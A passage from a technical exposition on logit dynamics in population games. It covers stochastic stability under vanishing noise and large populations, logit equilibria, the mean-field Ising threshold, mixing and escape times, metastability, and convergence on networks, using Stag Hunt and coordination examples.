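$$\mu_x = \frac{W(x)\, e^{-(M - f^N(x))/\eta}}{\sum_y W(y)\, e^{-(M - f^N(y))/\eta}}.$$

As $\eta$ goes to zero, the exponential vanishes at every state where $f^N$ is below its maximum and equals one at every state that attains it. All the probability therefore goes to the maximisers of $f^N$. If there are several, they share it in proportion to their multinomial weights.

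The example of 100 drivers and two roads has such a tie, between the states with 99 and 100 drivers on the road that can become congested. There are 100 ways to choose the driver who stays off that road, and one way for everyone to use it. As noise vanishes, the probability of the state with 99 drivers approaches 100/101 and that of the state with 100 approaches 1/101, so both are stochastically stable. Under imitation with one committed agent per road, these counts no longer matter and each state gets probability one half.

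How low the noise must be depends on the number of agents. In the Stag Hunt without self-matching, the first switch away from all-Hare lowers the potential by 2, but any of the $N$ agents can make it. The state with one stag hunter is therefore $N e^{-2/\eta}$ times as likely as all-Hare. At $\eta = 0.25$ this ratio is 0.034 for 100 agents and 3.4 for 10,000. In the larger population, all-Hare has a probability of only about 3.5 per cent, even though typically only three or four agents hunt stag. To keep the probability of all-Hare near one as the population grows, noise has to fall roughly in proportion to $1/\log N$.

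*Large deviations and stochastic stability in the small noise double limit* (Sandholm and Staudigl, 2016) uses a slightly weaker definition, which counts a state as stochastically stable unless its probability vanishes exponentially fast in $1/\eta$. For logit revision in a potential game with $N$ fixed, both definitions give the same stochastically stable states, because the probability of every state with less than the maximum potential vanishes at that rate.

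### Small populations can select a different state

The maximiser of $f^N$ can change with $N$. In the Stag Hunt with self-matching, all-Hare has potential 0 and all-Stag has

$$f^N(1) = N\bigl(\tfrac32 - 2\bigr) + \tfrac32 = \frac{3 - N}{2}.$$

This is positive for two agents, zero for three and negative for four or more. The potentials of the states, from no agents hunting stag to all of them doing so, are as follows.

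| Agents | Potential as the number of stag hunters rises from zero | Selected as noise vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, −0.5, 0.5 | All-Stag |
| 3 | 0, −1, −1, 0 | Both, with probability one half each |
| 4 | 0, −1.25, −1.75, −1.5, −0.5 | All-Hare |

With two agents at $\eta = 0.25$, the population spends 85 per cent of the time at all-Stag and 12 per cent at all-Hare.

Stag does well here because agents can meet themselves, so an agent who hunts stag always has at least one partner who does too. In a population of two, that partner accounts for half of the agent's matches. If agents meet only others, the $m$-th agent to switch to Stag gains $3(m-1)/(N-1) - 2$. These gains sum to $-N/2$, so all-Hare has a higher potential than all-Stag at every population size.

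The reversal can persist in much larger populations if the two conventions are nearly balanced. With self-matching and general payoffs, all-Stag has the higher potential when $N < s/(2h - s)$. If $h$ stays at 2 and $s$ rises from 3 to 3.9, this condition holds for every population of up to 38 agents.

### A large population at fixed noise

Now fix $\eta$ and let $N$ grow. The approximation that gave the growth rate of $K^N$ also gives the growth rate of each state's probability:

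$$\frac1N \log \mu_x \;\to\; \frac{f(x)}{\eta} + H(x) - \max_y\left\{\frac{f(y)}{\eta} + H(y)\right\}.$$

When the exponential growth rate of a state's probability is negative, that probability falls exponentially in $N$, while the number of states grows only like a power of $N$. The distribution therefore concentrates around the maximisers of the logit potential $f + \eta H$. Sandholm's *Simple Formulas for Stationary Distributions and Stochastically Stable States* (2006) derives this growth rate for two-strategy games, including those with nonlinear payoffs and any finite number of equilibria.

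In this limit, stochastic stability has to be defined in terms of neighbourhoods. The probability of any one grid point can go to zero simply because the grid becomes finer, as happened to all-Hare with 10,000 agents. A state is stochastically stable at fixed noise if the probability of every neighbourhood of it stays bounded away from zero as the population grows.

At a maximiser of the logit potential, no small shift of agents between strategies can raise it. The derivative of $H$ with respect to $x_i$ is $-\log x_i - 1$, which is infinite at $x_i = 0$, so every strategy has some players at the maximum. The first-order condition is that $F_i(x) - \eta \log x_i$ takes the same value for every strategy. Solving for the shares gives

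$$x_i = \frac{\exp(F_i(x)/\eta)}{\sum_k \exp(F_k(x)/\eta)}.$$

A state with this property is a logit equilibrium, also known as a quantal response equilibrium. In such a state, the share of agents playing each strategy equals the probability that a revising agent picks it.

Logit equilibria are also the states where a large population has no tendency to move. Suppose that each agent revises once per unit of time on average, and let $L_i(x)$ be the logit probability of strategy $i$. Strategy $i$ then gains agents at rate $L_i(x)$ and loses them at rate $x_i$, so the expected motion of the population is

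$$\dot x_i = L_i(x) - x_i.$$

This differential equation is the mean dynamic of the logit process. Over any fixed stretch of time, the path of a sufficiently large population stays close to the solution with probability near one. Sandholm explains this by the law of large numbers, since even a short interval contains many revisions made in nearly the same conditions. The approximation cannot hold for all time, because the random process eventually visits every state.

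The logit potential never falls along the mean dynamic, as Sandholm shows for a wider class of noisy choice rules. For logit the proof takes one line. The definition of $L_i$ gives $F_i = \eta \log L_i$ plus a term common to all strategies, and common terms cancel because the rates of change sum to zero. Hence

$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl[f(x) + \eta H(x)\bigr] = \sum_i \bigl(F_i - \eta\log x_i\bigr)\bigl(L_i - x_i\bigr) = \eta \sum_i \bigl(\log L_i - \log x_i\bigr)\bigl(L_i - x_i\bigr).$$

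The two factors in each product on the right have the same sign, so the sum is positive except at a logit equilibrium. The population climbs the logit potential to a nearby local maximum, and random fluctuations occasionally move it to another.

In the Stag Hunt at $\eta = 0.25$, Sandholm finds rest points where the share of stag hunters is 0.0003, 0.7650 and 0.9762. The outer two are peaks of the logit potential, and the middle one is the lowest point between them. A large population that starts with 80 per cent stag hunters will therefore follow the mean dynamic towards 98 per cent and stay there for a long time. But the stationary distribution strongly favours the Hare peak, because the logit potential is about 0 there and −0.495 at the Stag peak. Dividing the difference by $\eta$ gives 1.98 per agent, so with 100 agents the Stag peak is roughly $e^{-198}$ times as likely as the Hare peak.

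More noise can remove a peak. Above $\eta \approx 0.32$, the only logit equilibrium of the Stag Hunt is the one where most agents hunt hare. At $\eta = 1$, 19.6 per cent of agents hunt stag in this equilibrium, which is why the population of 100 spends so little time in either uniform state.

Noise can also change which peak is highest. In an example of Sandholm's, strategy 0 has payoff zero and strategy 1 has payoff $81x^2 - 108x + 203/6$ when a share $x$ of agents play it. The potential has a peak of 6.792 near an even split and a slightly higher one of 6.833 where everyone plays strategy 1. The even split has entropy 0.693 and the other state has none, so the even split is selected when $0.693\,\eta$ exceeds the 0.0415 difference in potential, or when $\eta$ is above about 0.06. As $\eta$ falls below that level, the selected share jumps from about one half to almost one.

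Similar games exist for any noise level, however low. Without knowing something about the payoffs, we therefore can't be sure that a prediction made in the limit of vanishing noise holds at a small positive noise level. With two strategies, though, lowering the noise can make the selection jump only to a more lopsided state, because it reduces the weight on entropy. If the selected state is at one end as noise vanishes, raising the noise may move the selection to the interior but never to the opposite end. Sandholm concludes that the prediction is robust when the only candidates are the two uniform states.

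### Taking both limits

The results so far involve three functions: $f^N$, $f + \eta H$ and $f$. In a large population with little noise, the differences between them become unimportant. To see this, take logarithms in the stationary distribution and multiply by $\eta/N$:

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\log\mu_x = \frac{f^N(x)}{N} + \frac{\eta}{N}\log W(x) - \frac{\eta}{N}\log K^N.$$

The multinomial weight lies between 1 and $n^N$. By the entropy bound, $\eta\log K^N$ lies between $M$ and $M + \eta N\log n$. Therefore

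$$\left|\frac{\eta}{N}\log\mu_x - \frac{f^N(x) - M}{N}\right| \;\le\; \eta \log n.$$

As $\eta$ goes to zero the right side vanishes, whatever $N$ is doing. As $N$ grows, $f^N/N$ converges to $f$. We can take noise to zero first, let the population grow first, or do both at once at any relative speed, and in every case

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\log\mu_x \;\to\; f(x) - \max_y f(y).$$

If the potential $f$ at a state is $\delta$ below its maximum, the state's probability is roughly $e^{-N\delta/\eta}$. As $N/\eta$ grows, only states close to the maximisers of $f$ can keep a non-negligible probability. If $f$ has a single maximiser, it is the unique stochastically stable state in both double limits.

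Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, proves the corresponding result for two-strategy games under a wide class of noisy best responses. The function to maximise depends on how quickly the chance of a mistake falls as the resulting payoff loss grows, and for logit it is $f$. Within this class, a modeller who trusts the choice rule does not have to decide whether rare mistakes or a large population mainly drives selection.

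### What ties do

The double limit determines only exponential rates, so it can't distinguish between states with the same rate. Sandholm gives the example of two states with probabilities $1/N$ and $1/\sqrt N$. Both have an exponential rate of zero, but the first becomes negligible relative to the second. He therefore calls all maximisers of the limiting potential weakly stochastically stable, although the probability of some may go to zero.

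Suppose stag pays 4 instead of 3. Then $f(x) = 2x^2 - 2x$, which is zero at both all-Hare and all-Stag. If agents meet only others, the two states have equal potential $f^N$ in every finite population, and the probability of each approaches one half as the noise goes to zero. If agents can also meet themselves, $f^N$ is higher by 2 at all-Stag, and the probability of all-Stag approaches one. The function $f$ is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it which prediction is right.

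A tie can make the order of limits matter under logit revision. Suppose there are three strategies, A, B and C, and players can be matched with themselves. Two partners get 1 each if both play A, 2 each if one plays B and the other C, and nothing otherwise. The limit potential is $f = \tfrac12 x_A^2 + 2x_Bx_C$. It reaches its maximum of $\tfrac12$ both when everyone plays A and when half the population plays B and half plays C.

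- If noise vanishes first, all-A wins. Its potential $f^N$ is $(N+1)/2$, while the even mixture of B and C has at most $N/2$.
- If the population grows first, the mixture wins. Entropy raises its logit potential by $\eta\log 2$, and this advantage applies to every agent, so it outweighs the fixed difference of one half in $f^N$.

With 100 agents, the mixture and all-A are about equally likely at $\eta = 0.0075$. The mixture has most of the probability at higher noise levels, and all-A has most of it at lower ones. Without self-matching, B-players and C-players no longer lose payoff from being matched with themselves, and the mixture is selected in both orders of limits.

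### A threshold at η = ½

Pure coordination between two strategies shows most clearly how entropy competes with payoffs. Let each agent earn 1 for meeting someone with the same strategy and 0 otherwise, so the payoff matrix is the identity. If a share $x$ plays strategy 1, the payoffs are $x$ and $1 - x$, and the logit potential is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[x^2 + (1-x)^2\bigr] + \eta H(x).$$

An even split is always a logit equilibrium, because both strategies have equal payoffs there. The second derivative at that point is $2 - 4\eta$. When $\eta > \tfrac12$, it is negative and the even split is the only peak. When $\eta < \tfrac12$, it is positive and the even split is a local minimum with a peak on each side.

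The equilibrium condition is easier to solve in terms of $m = 2x - 1$, the difference between the shares of the two strategies. It becomes

$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{m}{2\eta}\right).$$

This is the equation of the Curie–Weiss model of magnetism, a version of the Ising model in which every atom is pulled equally towards the direction of every other atom. Blume and Durlauf's *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models* gives the general equation as $m = \tanh\beta(h + Jm)$, where $m$ is the average direction, $J$ is the strength of the attraction, $h$ is an outside field and $\beta$ is the inverse of temperature. With $h = 0$, the equation has one solution if $\beta J \le 1$ and three if $\beta J > 1$. Pure coordination has $\beta J = 1/(2\eta)$, so the threshold is $\eta = \tfrac12$. It corresponds to the Curie point, the temperature above which a magnet loses its magnetisation.

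The Stag Hunt fits the same equation with $\beta J = 0.75/\eta$ and $\beta h = -0.25/\eta$. Its outside field points towards Hare, so its two peaks are never equally high. In pure coordination the strategies are interchangeable, so each peak gets exactly half of the probability.

The size of the fluctuations follows from the shape of the peaks. The probability of a state is roughly $\exp(N[f/\eta + H])$, so near a smooth peak at $x^*$ it looks like a normal distribution. Its variance is one over $N$ times the curvature. Measured in numbers of agents, the standard deviation is

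$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{1/\bigl(x^*(1-x^*)\bigr) - 2/\eta}}.$$

Above the threshold, the standard deviation equals $\tfrac12\sqrt N / \sqrt{1 - 1/(2\eta)}$. It would be $\tfrac12\sqrt N$ if agents chose by tossing fair coins. The incentive to coordinate makes the fluctuations larger, and they grow as $\eta$ falls toward $\tfrac12$.

At the threshold the curvature is zero, so the quartic term in the expansion determines the shape of the distribution near its peak. The probability of $m$ is roughly proportional to $\exp(-Nm^4/12)$. Typical values of $m$ are therefore of order $N^{-1/4}$, and the standard deviation is about $0.54\,N^{3/4}$ agents. The table gives the results for 10,000 agents.

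| Noise level η | Share playing the more popular strategy at a peak | Standard deviation around the peak, in agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 540 |
| 0.4 | 85.5% | 57 |
| 0.25 | 97.9% | 16 |

Below the threshold, fluctuations around each peak are again of order $\sqrt N$, but over the very long run the population visits both peaks. At $\eta = 0.4$, the number playing strategy 1 is near 8,550 half the time and near 1,450 the other half. Its long-run average is 5,000, which the population almost never visits. Even with 100 agents, a state at either peak is about 50 times as likely as an even split. Blume and Durlauf make the same point about the solution $m = 0$, which satisfies the equilibrium equation at every temperature but has very little probability under the stationary distribution at low temperature.

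### Imitation removes the entropy term

Imitation with one committed agent per strategy removes the multinomial weight, so the growth rate is $f(x)/\eta$, with no entropy term. A large population therefore concentrates on the maximisers of $f$ at any fixed noise level.

Pure coordination then has no threshold. Near a uniform state, each additional agent who plays the minority strategy lowers the potential by about 1, which multiplies the state's probability by $e^{-1/\eta}$. At $\eta = 1$ the average number of such agents is 0.58, however large the population. Under direct choice at the same noise level, half of the population plays each strategy. In the Stag Hunt at $\eta = 1$, a large imitating population has only 0.16 stag hunters on average, because there are almost no stag hunters to copy. Under direct choice, a fifth of agents hunt stag.

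### Imitation with mutation

Committed agents keep an imitating population from getting stuck on one strategy, and so does mutation, in which agents occasionally switch strategies at random. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson found that with mutation, the order of the limits in population size and noise can matter even without a tie.

Sandholm illustrates their finding with a game in which agents prefer to differ from their partners. Two partners who choose the same strategy get 1 each. Otherwise, the one playing strategy 1 gets 3 and the one playing strategy 0 gets 2. When a share $x$ plays strategy 1, the payoffs are $3 - 2x$ for strategy 1 and $1 + x$ for strategy 0, so the only equilibrium is at $x = \tfrac23$. Agents switch to the other strategy at a rate equal to that strategy's share times its payoff, plus a mutation rate $\varepsilon$. Sandholm computes the stationary distribution for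 four cases.

| Agents | Mutation rate ε | Stationary distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | Widely spread around a peak at 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | Narrow, with its peak at 0.63 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | Bell-shaped around 0.68, with 4.6% of the probability at $x = 1$ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 82.9% of the probability at $x = 1$ |

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the distribution narrows around the mean dynamic's rest point, 0.6296, as the population grows. If mutations then become rarer, this point approaches the equilibrium at $\tfrac23$. If mutations vanish first, all the probability goes to the state where everyone plays strategy 1, and it stays there as the population grows. That state is not an equilibrium, since a single agent who switched would earn about 2 instead of 1.

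The uniform state is stochastically stable because imitators cannot copy a better strategy that nobody plays. The population leaves this state only after a mutation, which takes a time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. It can reach the uniform state from the equilibrium without any mutation, but only by moving against its usual drift, which is very unlikely. For fixed $N$, a low enough mutation rate makes leaving the uniform state even less likely than reaching it. Consistent with this explanation, when $\varepsilon$ falls by a factor of 100, the odds of the uniform state against all others rise by the same factor, from about 0.048 to 4.8.

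A larger population is exponentially less likely to reach the uniform state, but its mutation rate is the same. With 1,000 agents in this game, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about $3 \times 10^{-50}$ for the population to spend half its time with everyone playing strategy 1.

Logit agents would not get stuck in this way, because they consider strategies that nobody plays. At $x = 1$ they would see that strategy 0 has the higher payoff and switch to it. Committed agents keep imitators from getting stuck too. Sandholm proves for two-strategy games that, with a fixed positive number of committed agents for each strategy, both orders of limits give the same prediction as the large-population limit. A revising agent in a uniform population then meets a committed agent with probability of order $1/N$, which falls far more slowly as $N$ grows than the probability of a long move against the drift.

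### Which limit suits which application

Most of the literature follows Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and Young in taking noise to zero, partly because general methods can find the stochastically stable states in that limit without computing the distribution. But economic agents make mistakes quite often. In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson attribute the noise mainly to errors in learning, keep it bounded away from zero and let the population grow. Sandholm agrees that this is usually the better choice in economics. He finds the choice less clear in biology, where organisms inherit their strategies and mutations may be rare.

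The accuracy of the small-noise prediction depends on population size as much as on the field of application. In the game where agents prefer to differ, a mutation rate of $10^{-7}$ is low enough for the prediction to be a fair guide with 100 organisms, but far too high with 1,000. Transitions between equilibria also become much slower as noise falls, so a prediction that still holds at moderate noise is more likely to matter in practice.

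Logit revision in a potential game can often be analyzed without choosing a limit. With a few agents, the exact formula gives the whole distribution at the actual noise level, including the effects of the matching rule. With many agents, the logit potential gives the location and width of the peaks. The limit $f$ is useful for ranking equilibria when noise is low, provided that the differences in $f$ between them are large compared with $\eta\log n$, and that $N$ times these differences is large compared with the leftover terms in $f^N$.

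## How long does the population take to reach the stationary distribution?

In the Stag Hunt with 100 agents, self-matching and $\eta = 0.25$, the stationary distribution puts about 96 per cent of the probability on all-Hare and almost none on all-Stag. But a population that starts at all-Stag makes about 11 million revisions on average, or 113,000 per agent, before it moves to Hare. If each agent revises once a week, that takes more than 2,000 years, so anyone observing this population would see it hunt stag even though the long-run prediction is correct.

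The mixing time is the number of revisions needed to bring the distribution of the state close to the stationary distribution from any starting state. Closeness is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of states, and the usual threshold is 1/4. Auletta and colleagues, who proposed the stationary distribution as a solution concept, also want the population to reach it quickly from every starting state.

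The escape time is the time the population takes to leave the neighborhood of a given local maximum of the logit potential $f + \eta H$. In the example, it determines the mixing time because the distance from the stationary distribution is almost exactly the probability that the population has not yet left Stag. This probability decays exponentially and falls to 1/4 after 1.39 times the mean escape time, so the mixing time is about 16 million revisions. A population that starts with 50 stag hunters gets close to the stationary distribution within ten revisions per agent, but the mixing time is measured from the worst starting state.

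### The barrier between Stag and Hare

To get from one peak of the logit potential to another, the population has to cross the low ground between them. The drop from the peak to the lowest point on the way is the barrier, and the escape time grows like

$$\exp\left(\frac{N \times \text{barrier height}}{\eta}\right).$$

If we ignore entropy, as in the small-noise limit, and use $f(x) = \tfrac32x^2 - 2x$, then $f$ is $-\tfrac12$ at all-Stag and $-\tfrac23$ at the low point, so the barrier is $\tfrac16$ per agent. With 100 agents and $\eta = 0.25$, the exponent is 67. With entropy included, the logit potential is −0.4948 at the Stag peak and −0.5159 at the low point, where 76.5 per cent of agents hunt stag. The barrier is then only 0.021 per agent, and the exponent is 8.4.

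| Noise level η | Exponent out of Stag, from $f$ alone | Exponent with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 8.4 |
| 0.1 | 167 | 104 |
| 0.05 | 333 | 270 |

The gap, about 60 in every row, comes from the number of ways the population can be partly converted. Each profile with 66 stag hunters is $e^{-69}$ times as likely as all-Stag, but there are about $6 \times 10^{26}$ such profiles, so together they are almost a thousandth as likely as all-Stag. As noise vanishes, the gap becomes small relative to the exponent, so the small-noise formula gives the right growth rate, but it still overstates the waiting time by a factor of around $e^{60}$.

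At $\eta = 0.25$, agents at all-Stag make a mistake in only 1.8 per cent of revisions, but the formula is still useless for estimating waiting times. It gives about $10^{29}$ revisions per agent, whereas the true figure is 113,000.

We can calculate the true figure because the states lie on a line. The expected number of revisions needed to get from $m$ stag hunters to $m-1$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{j \ge m} \mu_j}{\mu_m P_{m,m-1}}.$$

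To see why, suppose the population is put back at $m$ whenever it steps down to $m-1$. It then visits the states from $m$ upwards in proportion to their stationary probabilities. The fraction is one over the frequency of these steps down, which is the average number of revisions between them. Adding up these averages from the Stag peak down to Hare gives the 11 million revisions. The population steps from 77 stag hunters to 76 about once in 1.1 million revisions, but it usually climbs back, so it takes around ten of these steps to reach Hare.

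$e^{8.4}$ is about 4,500, and the escape time per agent is 25 times that. This ratio depends on the widths of the peak and the low point and on the small terms by which $f^N$ differs from $Nf$, and it hardly changes with $N$. Doubling the population to 200 therefore raises the escape time to roughly 500 million revisions per agent.

From Hare, the barrier is $\tfrac23$ without entropy and 0.516 with it, which still gives an exponent of 206 and an expected escape time of about $10^{88}$ revisions per agent. This barrier makes Hare the long-run prediction, but it does not affect the mixing time, which depends on how long the population takes to leave the Stag peak. Above $\eta \approx 0.32$, the Stag peak no longer exists and the population leaves within a modest number of revisions per agent.

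### Large deviations

With more than two strategies, the population can escape along many paths, and we need to know which is the most likely. Sandholm and Staudigl identify it using a large-deviation principle, a theorem about how fast the probability of an atypical path shrinks as the population grows.

Over a short period, a large population makes many revisions in nearly the same state $x$. Let $\nu(z)$ be the probability of each possible move $z$, and suppose that the moves actually occur in proportions $\lambda(z)$. The probability of this decays exponentially in the number of revisions, at a rate equal to the relative entropy of $\lambda$ with respect to $\nu$, which is zero only when the two are equal. Many proportions $\lambda$ produce the same overall motion, and the likeliest is the one with the smallest relative entropy. Let $L(x, v)$ be this minimum when the population at $x$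 moves with velocity $v$. It is zero only if $v$ is the velocity given by the mean dynamic. The cost of a path $\phi$ of length $T$ is

$$c(\phi) = \int_0^T L(\phi_t, \dot\phi_t)\,dt,$$

and Sandholm and Staudigl prove that the probability of staying close to the path is about $e^{-Nc(\phi)}$. If $C$ is the lowest cost of any path out of a region around a stable state, the exit time in revisions per agent is of order $e^{NC}$, both on average and with probability near one.

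In most games we can find $C$ only numerically. For logit choice in potential games, Sandholm and Staudigl show that the cheapest path from the stable state $x^*$ to a state $y$ costs

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\Bigl[\bigl(f(x^*) + \eta H(x^*)\bigr) - \bigl(f(y) + \eta H(y)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

This is the barrier formula again. By detailed balance, a path from $x^*$ to $y$ is as frequent in the long run as the same path backwards. The population can return from $y$ to $x^*$ by following the mean dynamic, and the probability of this is not exponentially small in the population size. The outward path is therefore rare only to the extent that $y$ is rarer than $x^*$, and the most likely way out follows the mean dynamic in reverse. Sandholm and Staudigl's own proof does not need the finite process to be reversible.

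One of their examples has three parallel roads with delays of $1 + 8u$, $2 + 4u$ and 4 when a share $u$ of drivers uses them. At $\eta = 0.25$ the population settles at shares of about 36, 45 and 20 per cent. Raising the third share to 30 per cent lowers the logit potential, divided by $\eta$, by at least 0.09. Such an excursion takes time of order $e^{9}$ to occur with 100 drivers and $e^{90}$ with 1,000. Excursions that involve the third road are the easiest because its delay does not change with traffic, so the road itself does not push drivers back towards the usual shares.

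Sandholm and Staudigl state the explicit formula for games with a single stable state and only sketch the proof of the exit times. The same exit times apply to a region inside the basin of attraction of one stable state among several. For a larger region, the average exit time can mislead, since the population may get stuck near another stable state on the way out. Their 2016 paper, where noise vanishes before the population grows, treats transitions between several equilibria. The cost of a revision is then the payoff the agent gives up. In a class of coordination games with three strategies, the most likely exit from a convention involves agents switching to only one of the two other strategies.

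### Bounds for whole classes of games

Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, prove bounds on the mixing time for named players. Let each of $N$ players have at most $n$ strategies, and let $\Delta V$ be the difference between the highest and the lowest potential. At every noise level the mixing time is at most of order

$$nN\,e^{\Delta V/\eta}\Bigl(\frac{\Delta V}{\eta} + N\log n\Bigr).$$

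The proof compares the process with one in which players choose at random, and that process mixes in on the order of $N\log N$ revisions. For the Stag Hunt example, $\Delta V$ is 65.7, so the bound contains $e^{263}$, while the true mixing time is about $e^{17}$ revisions. The bound is loose because it uses the whole range of the potential, including the barrier to leaving Hare.

For low noise, $\Delta V$ can be replaced with $\zeta$, the largest unavoidable drop in potential in moving from one profile to another with at least as high a potential. The mixing time is $e^{\zeta/\eta}$, up to a correction in the exponent that becomes small relative to $\zeta/\eta$ as $\eta$ vanishes. This bound is tight in the limit, but in the Stag Hunt it gives $e^{69}$ at $\eta = 0.25$. The entropy that lowers the barrier appears only in the correction.

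At the other extreme, mixing takes only order $N \log N$ revisions if $\eta$ exceeds $N$ times the largest change in potential from a single switch. This condition is also conservative, since it would require $\eta$ to be about 200 in the Stag Hunt, where the barrier is already gone at $\eta = 0.32$.

Bottlenecks give lower bounds on the mixing time. If a set of states has at most half of the stationary probability, the mixing time is at least 1/(4p), where p is the probability that the next revision takes the population out of the set, given that it is in the set. For the states with 77 or more stag hunters, p is one in 1.1 million, so mixing takes at least 277,000 revisions.

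In some games, the mixing time stays bounded as noise vanishes. Suppose every player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. Under the logit rule, a player picks it with probability at least $1/n$ at every noise level. Once everyone has revised, all are playing their dominant strategies with probability at least $n^{-N}$. Auletta and colleagues use this to bound the mixing time by order $n^N N\log N$. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) proves a similar bound, of order $n^N$ rounds, when all players revise at once.

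These bounds are still exponential in $N$, and a simple example shows why. Suppose every player gets 0 if all choose the first strategy and −1 otherwise. The first strategy is dominant, but a player has a reason to prefer it only when everyone else has chosen it. Until then, revising players choose at random. Although there is no barrier to cross, mixing takes more than 260,000 revisions at low noise with 20 players and two strategies.

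### Fast, critical and slow regimes

In pure coordination, the speed of convergence changes at the same threshold as the stationary distribution, $\eta = \tfrac12$. The game is equivalent to the Curie–Weiss model in physics, also called the mean-field Ising model. Levin, Luczak and Peres (2007) work out the speed of convergence below, at and above the threshold in *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*.

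Above the threshold the population mixes after about

$$\frac{N \log N}{2\bigl(1 - 1/(2\eta)\bigr)}$$

revisions. The mean dynamic explains the formula. Let $m$ be the difference between the shares of the two strategies. Near an even split, $m$ shrinks at rate $1 - 1/(2\eta)$, and it must fall to order $1/\sqrt N$, the size of the random fluctuations. Levin and colleagues also prove that convergence is abrupt: the distance from the stationary distribution falls from near one to near zero within a period in which each agent revises only a bounded number of times.

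At the threshold this rate is zero, and the pull towards an even split is about $m^3/3$. This is very weak when $m$ is small, and fluctuations are of order $N^{-1/4}$. They take order $\sqrt N$ revisions per agent to reach that size, or $N^{3/2}$ in total. Below the threshold the even split is a barrier, and the mixing time is exponential in $N$. The table combines these results with the barrier heights; the last three rows give only orders of magnitude.

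| Noise level η | Revisions per agent | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\log N$ | 5 | 9 |
| 0.6 | $3\log N$ | 14 | 28 |
| 0.5 | $\sqrt N$ | 10 | 100 |
| 0.4 | $e^{0.036N}$ | $e^{3.6}$ | $e^{359}$ |
| 0.25 | $e^{0.33N}$ | $e^{33}$ | $e^{3265}$ |

At $\eta = 0.4$, a population of 100 changes its convention often enough that an observer could see the behavior its stationary distribution describes. With 10,000 agents, the stationary distribution still gives each convention probability one half, but the first convention to form will last for any practical length of time.

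Levin and colleagues also study a restricted process below the threshold. Whenever a revision would put strategy 1 in the minority, they swap the names of the two strategies, so at least half of the agents always play strategy 1. This process mixes in on the order of $N\log N$ revisions. The population therefore settles quickly on the side of the barrier where it starts, and almost all of the mixing time is the time it takes to cross.

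### Behaviour before mixing

A system is metastable if it behaves for a long time as though it had reached equilibrium and then moves elsewhere. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011) define this formally in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*. A distribution $\mu$ over the population's states is $(\varepsilon, T)$-metastable if, when the initial state is drawn from $\mu$, the distribution of the state stays within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$ for at least $T$ revisions. The pseudo-mixing time is the number of revisions it takes for the distribution of the state to get within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$ when the population starts from a given state.

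For the Stag Hunt with 100 agents, the stationary distribution restricted to the Stag side is metastable. Under this distribution, about 98 agents hunt stag, give or take two. A population that starts with 90 stag hunters can reach it within a few revisions per agent, and it remains a good prediction for thousands of revisions per agent. Making this prediction also requires knowing which side the population started on.

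Auletta and colleagues study pure coordination when every player interacts with every other. If noise is small compared with $1/\log N$, each uniform state is metastable for a time that grows faster than any power of $N$, and the population reaches one of them in polynomial time when it starts with a large enough majority. They also analyse a game in which all players want to take the same action, and find a metastable distribution even though the population quickly leaves every small set of states to which that distribution gives positive probability. Metastability therefore doesn't require a local maximum of the potential, since a population can also stay on a wide plateau for a long time.

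Ferraioli and Ventre (2012), in *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games*, construct a potential game with no metastable distributions, meaning distributions that remain stable for longer than any power of $N$. They then prove that every starting profile leads to such a distribution if the potential keeps essentially the same shape as players are added. Their proof divides the profiles into sets that the players leave quickly and sets that are hard to leave but easy to mix within. The players reach a metastable distribution in polynomial time only if noise is not too low compared with the potential differences between neighbouring profiles. At very low noise the process resembles best response, which can take very long to reach an equilibrium.

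### Networks

The barriers discussed so far are proportional to $N$ because every agent responds to the whole population. When agents interact with only a few neighbours, a new convention can become established locally and spread.

On a ring, each agent earns its average Stag Hunt payoff against two neighbours. If all agents start with Stag and $\eta = 0.25$, a revising agent switches to Hare by mistake with probability 0.018. Each of its neighbours then has one partner of each kind and expects 2 from Hare and 1.5 from Stag, so it picks Hare with probability 0.88 when it revises. A cluster of hare hunters therefore usually grows at both ends. A rough calculation gives about 20 revisions per agent until 95 per cent hunt hare, compared with 113,000 when 100 agents all interact with each other. The time on the ring hardly depends on $N$, because a longer ring has proportionally more places for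 clusters to start.

Hare spreads because it is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. In 1993, Glenn Ellison used a slightly different noisy rule to compare the ring with a population in which everyone interacts with everyone else. He found that a large fraction of players on the ring eventually choose the risk-dominant strategy. Peyton Young later obtained similar results for logit choice on more general networks.

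In pure coordination neither strategy is risk-dominant, so clusters have no tendency to grow, but convergence on a ring is still fast at moderate noise. Auletta and colleagues' 2012 paper gives a mixing time of order $e^{1/\eta} N\log N$ when agents earn the average of their payoffs against two neighbours. At $\eta = 0.25$, their proof implies a mixing time of at most 167 revisions per agent for 100 agents and 231 for 1,000. If every agent interacted with every other, the times would be around $e^{33}$ and $e^{327}$. The population on the ring does not settle on a single convention, however. In the stationary distribution, about 12 per cent of neighbouring pairs play different strategies, and clusters average eight or nine agents.

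At much lower noise, new clusters appear so rarely that the existing ones merge first. The boundary between two clusters moves at random, since an agent there has one neighbour of each kind and is indifferent. In their work on metastability, Auletta and colleagues show that the population then approaches a mixture of the two uniform states, with weights close to the initial shares of the two strategies. If 30 per cent of agents start with strategy 1, it takes over with a probability of about 30 per cent. When one strategy is better, it almost certainly takes over from a small initial group, whose size need not grow with the ring.

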